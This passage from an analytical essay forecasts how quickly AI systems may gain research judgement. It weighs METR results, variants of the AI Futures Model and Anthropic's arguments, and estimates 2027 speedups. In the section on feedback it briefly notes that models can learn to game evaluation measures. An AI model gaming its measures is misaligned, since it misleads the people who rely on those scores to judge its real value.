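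A year's improvement from clearly below to borderline above is hard to extrapolate. The ratings don't show how far a borderline design is from the work of the best researchers, and a model might need much longer to close that gap. Matt Putz, who contributed to the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Why judgement may take longer to learn

Reinforcement learning has made models better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

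Feedback on the choice of research directions could take a lot of work to gather. Suppose an ordinary researcher picks a successful direction 10% of the time and a better researcher does so 15% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart reliably would take about 700 directions from each, all followed to the end. A company can easily have a model attempt 700 coding problems, but it can't devote months of work and many chips to each of 1,400 research directions.

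Some parts of research judgement give quicker feedback than others. ronbodkin distinguishes judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale from judging whether a better score means a better model in practice. A company can check the first by running the larger experiment. The second is much harder to check, because models can learn to game the measure and a model's real value may appear only after people use it.

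In the AI Futures Model, AI research taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin's variant of the model keeps that rate for judging scale but lowers it to 0.5 for judging real value. It also has researchers divide their time between implementation, judging experiments and overseeing agents. If both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, the variant's predicted date for TED-AI moves from February 2029 to June 2027, 20 months earlier.

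In the AI Futures Model, the best researcher's taste is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The table shows how long AI would take to get from the median to that level, and why the rate matters so much.

| Yearly gain at the 2025 pace | Progress at the 2025 pace | Progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 1 standard deviation | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
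| 0.5 standard deviations | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |

If AI had median taste in September 2026 and progress continued at twice the 2025 pace, AI would match the best researcher's taste by March 2027 at the fastest rate, close to the February date from the filtered model. At 0.5 standard deviations a year, it would take until late 2029.

Nobody has measured the right rate. The AI Futures Project's estimate comes from AI's past progress on measurable abilities, so it may be too high for judgement that is hard to score. But ronbodkin's slower rate is an assumption too.

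### Why research skill may follow coding quickly

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a time and then learn. It cites earlier examples such as explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, which also once seemed to need human understanding. On the company's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A Claude model judged those sessions, and people still supplied the problems, but the rise shows that vague instructions alone no longer prevent an agent from succeeding.

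Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI is incremental. A team scales something up, sees what breaks and fixes it, while ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. If so, AI might not need exceptional taste to take over most of the research.

The history of algorithms only partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to two ideas, one of them the Transformer. A company that made only incremental improvements would have missed most of those gains. But such ideas are so rare that a company could go several years without needing one, and during that time AI that was good only at incremental work could speed up progress a lot.

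Automated coding may also make it easier to train a model's judgement. Agents can run many small experiments and record which predictions came true, giving the model more examples to learn from. This would help most with judgements that a small experiment can test, and less with deciding whether the experiment measured the right thing. The extra runs would also use chips that the company needs for its other research.

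Agents already match or beat skilled people on many checkable tasks, but METR's staff found none of the agents' evaluation designs useful. The gap between agents doing checkable work well and choosing directions well therefore seems more likely to be a year or more than a few months, unless progress speeds up a great deal further. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement to choose which problems matter.

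### What each view predicts for 2027

If research skill follows coding quickly, agents should produce evaluations that experts want to use by about the middle of 2027. They should also start choosing and completing research projects without human instruction, so the share of fully autonomous work at Anthropic would rise from zero. By the end of that year, the best human researchers would no longer improve the agents' choices much, and better taste would speed up progress beyond what faster coding could.

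If agents' judgement lags behind their other skills, they will still improve rapidly in 2027. They may complete assignments that take a person weeks, as Anthropic expects from the trend in task length. But people will still have to choose the assignments and decide which results to trust, and more of the companies' work will wait for those decisions.

The speedup should then level off. If direction-setting was half the original work and σ is 0.5, Greenblatt's formula limits overall progress to about 1.75 times its old pace. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic is already close to that limit. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 2.1. A threefold overall speedup from AI in 2027 would be hard to explain unless AI had taken over much of the direction-setting or was helping people do it far better.
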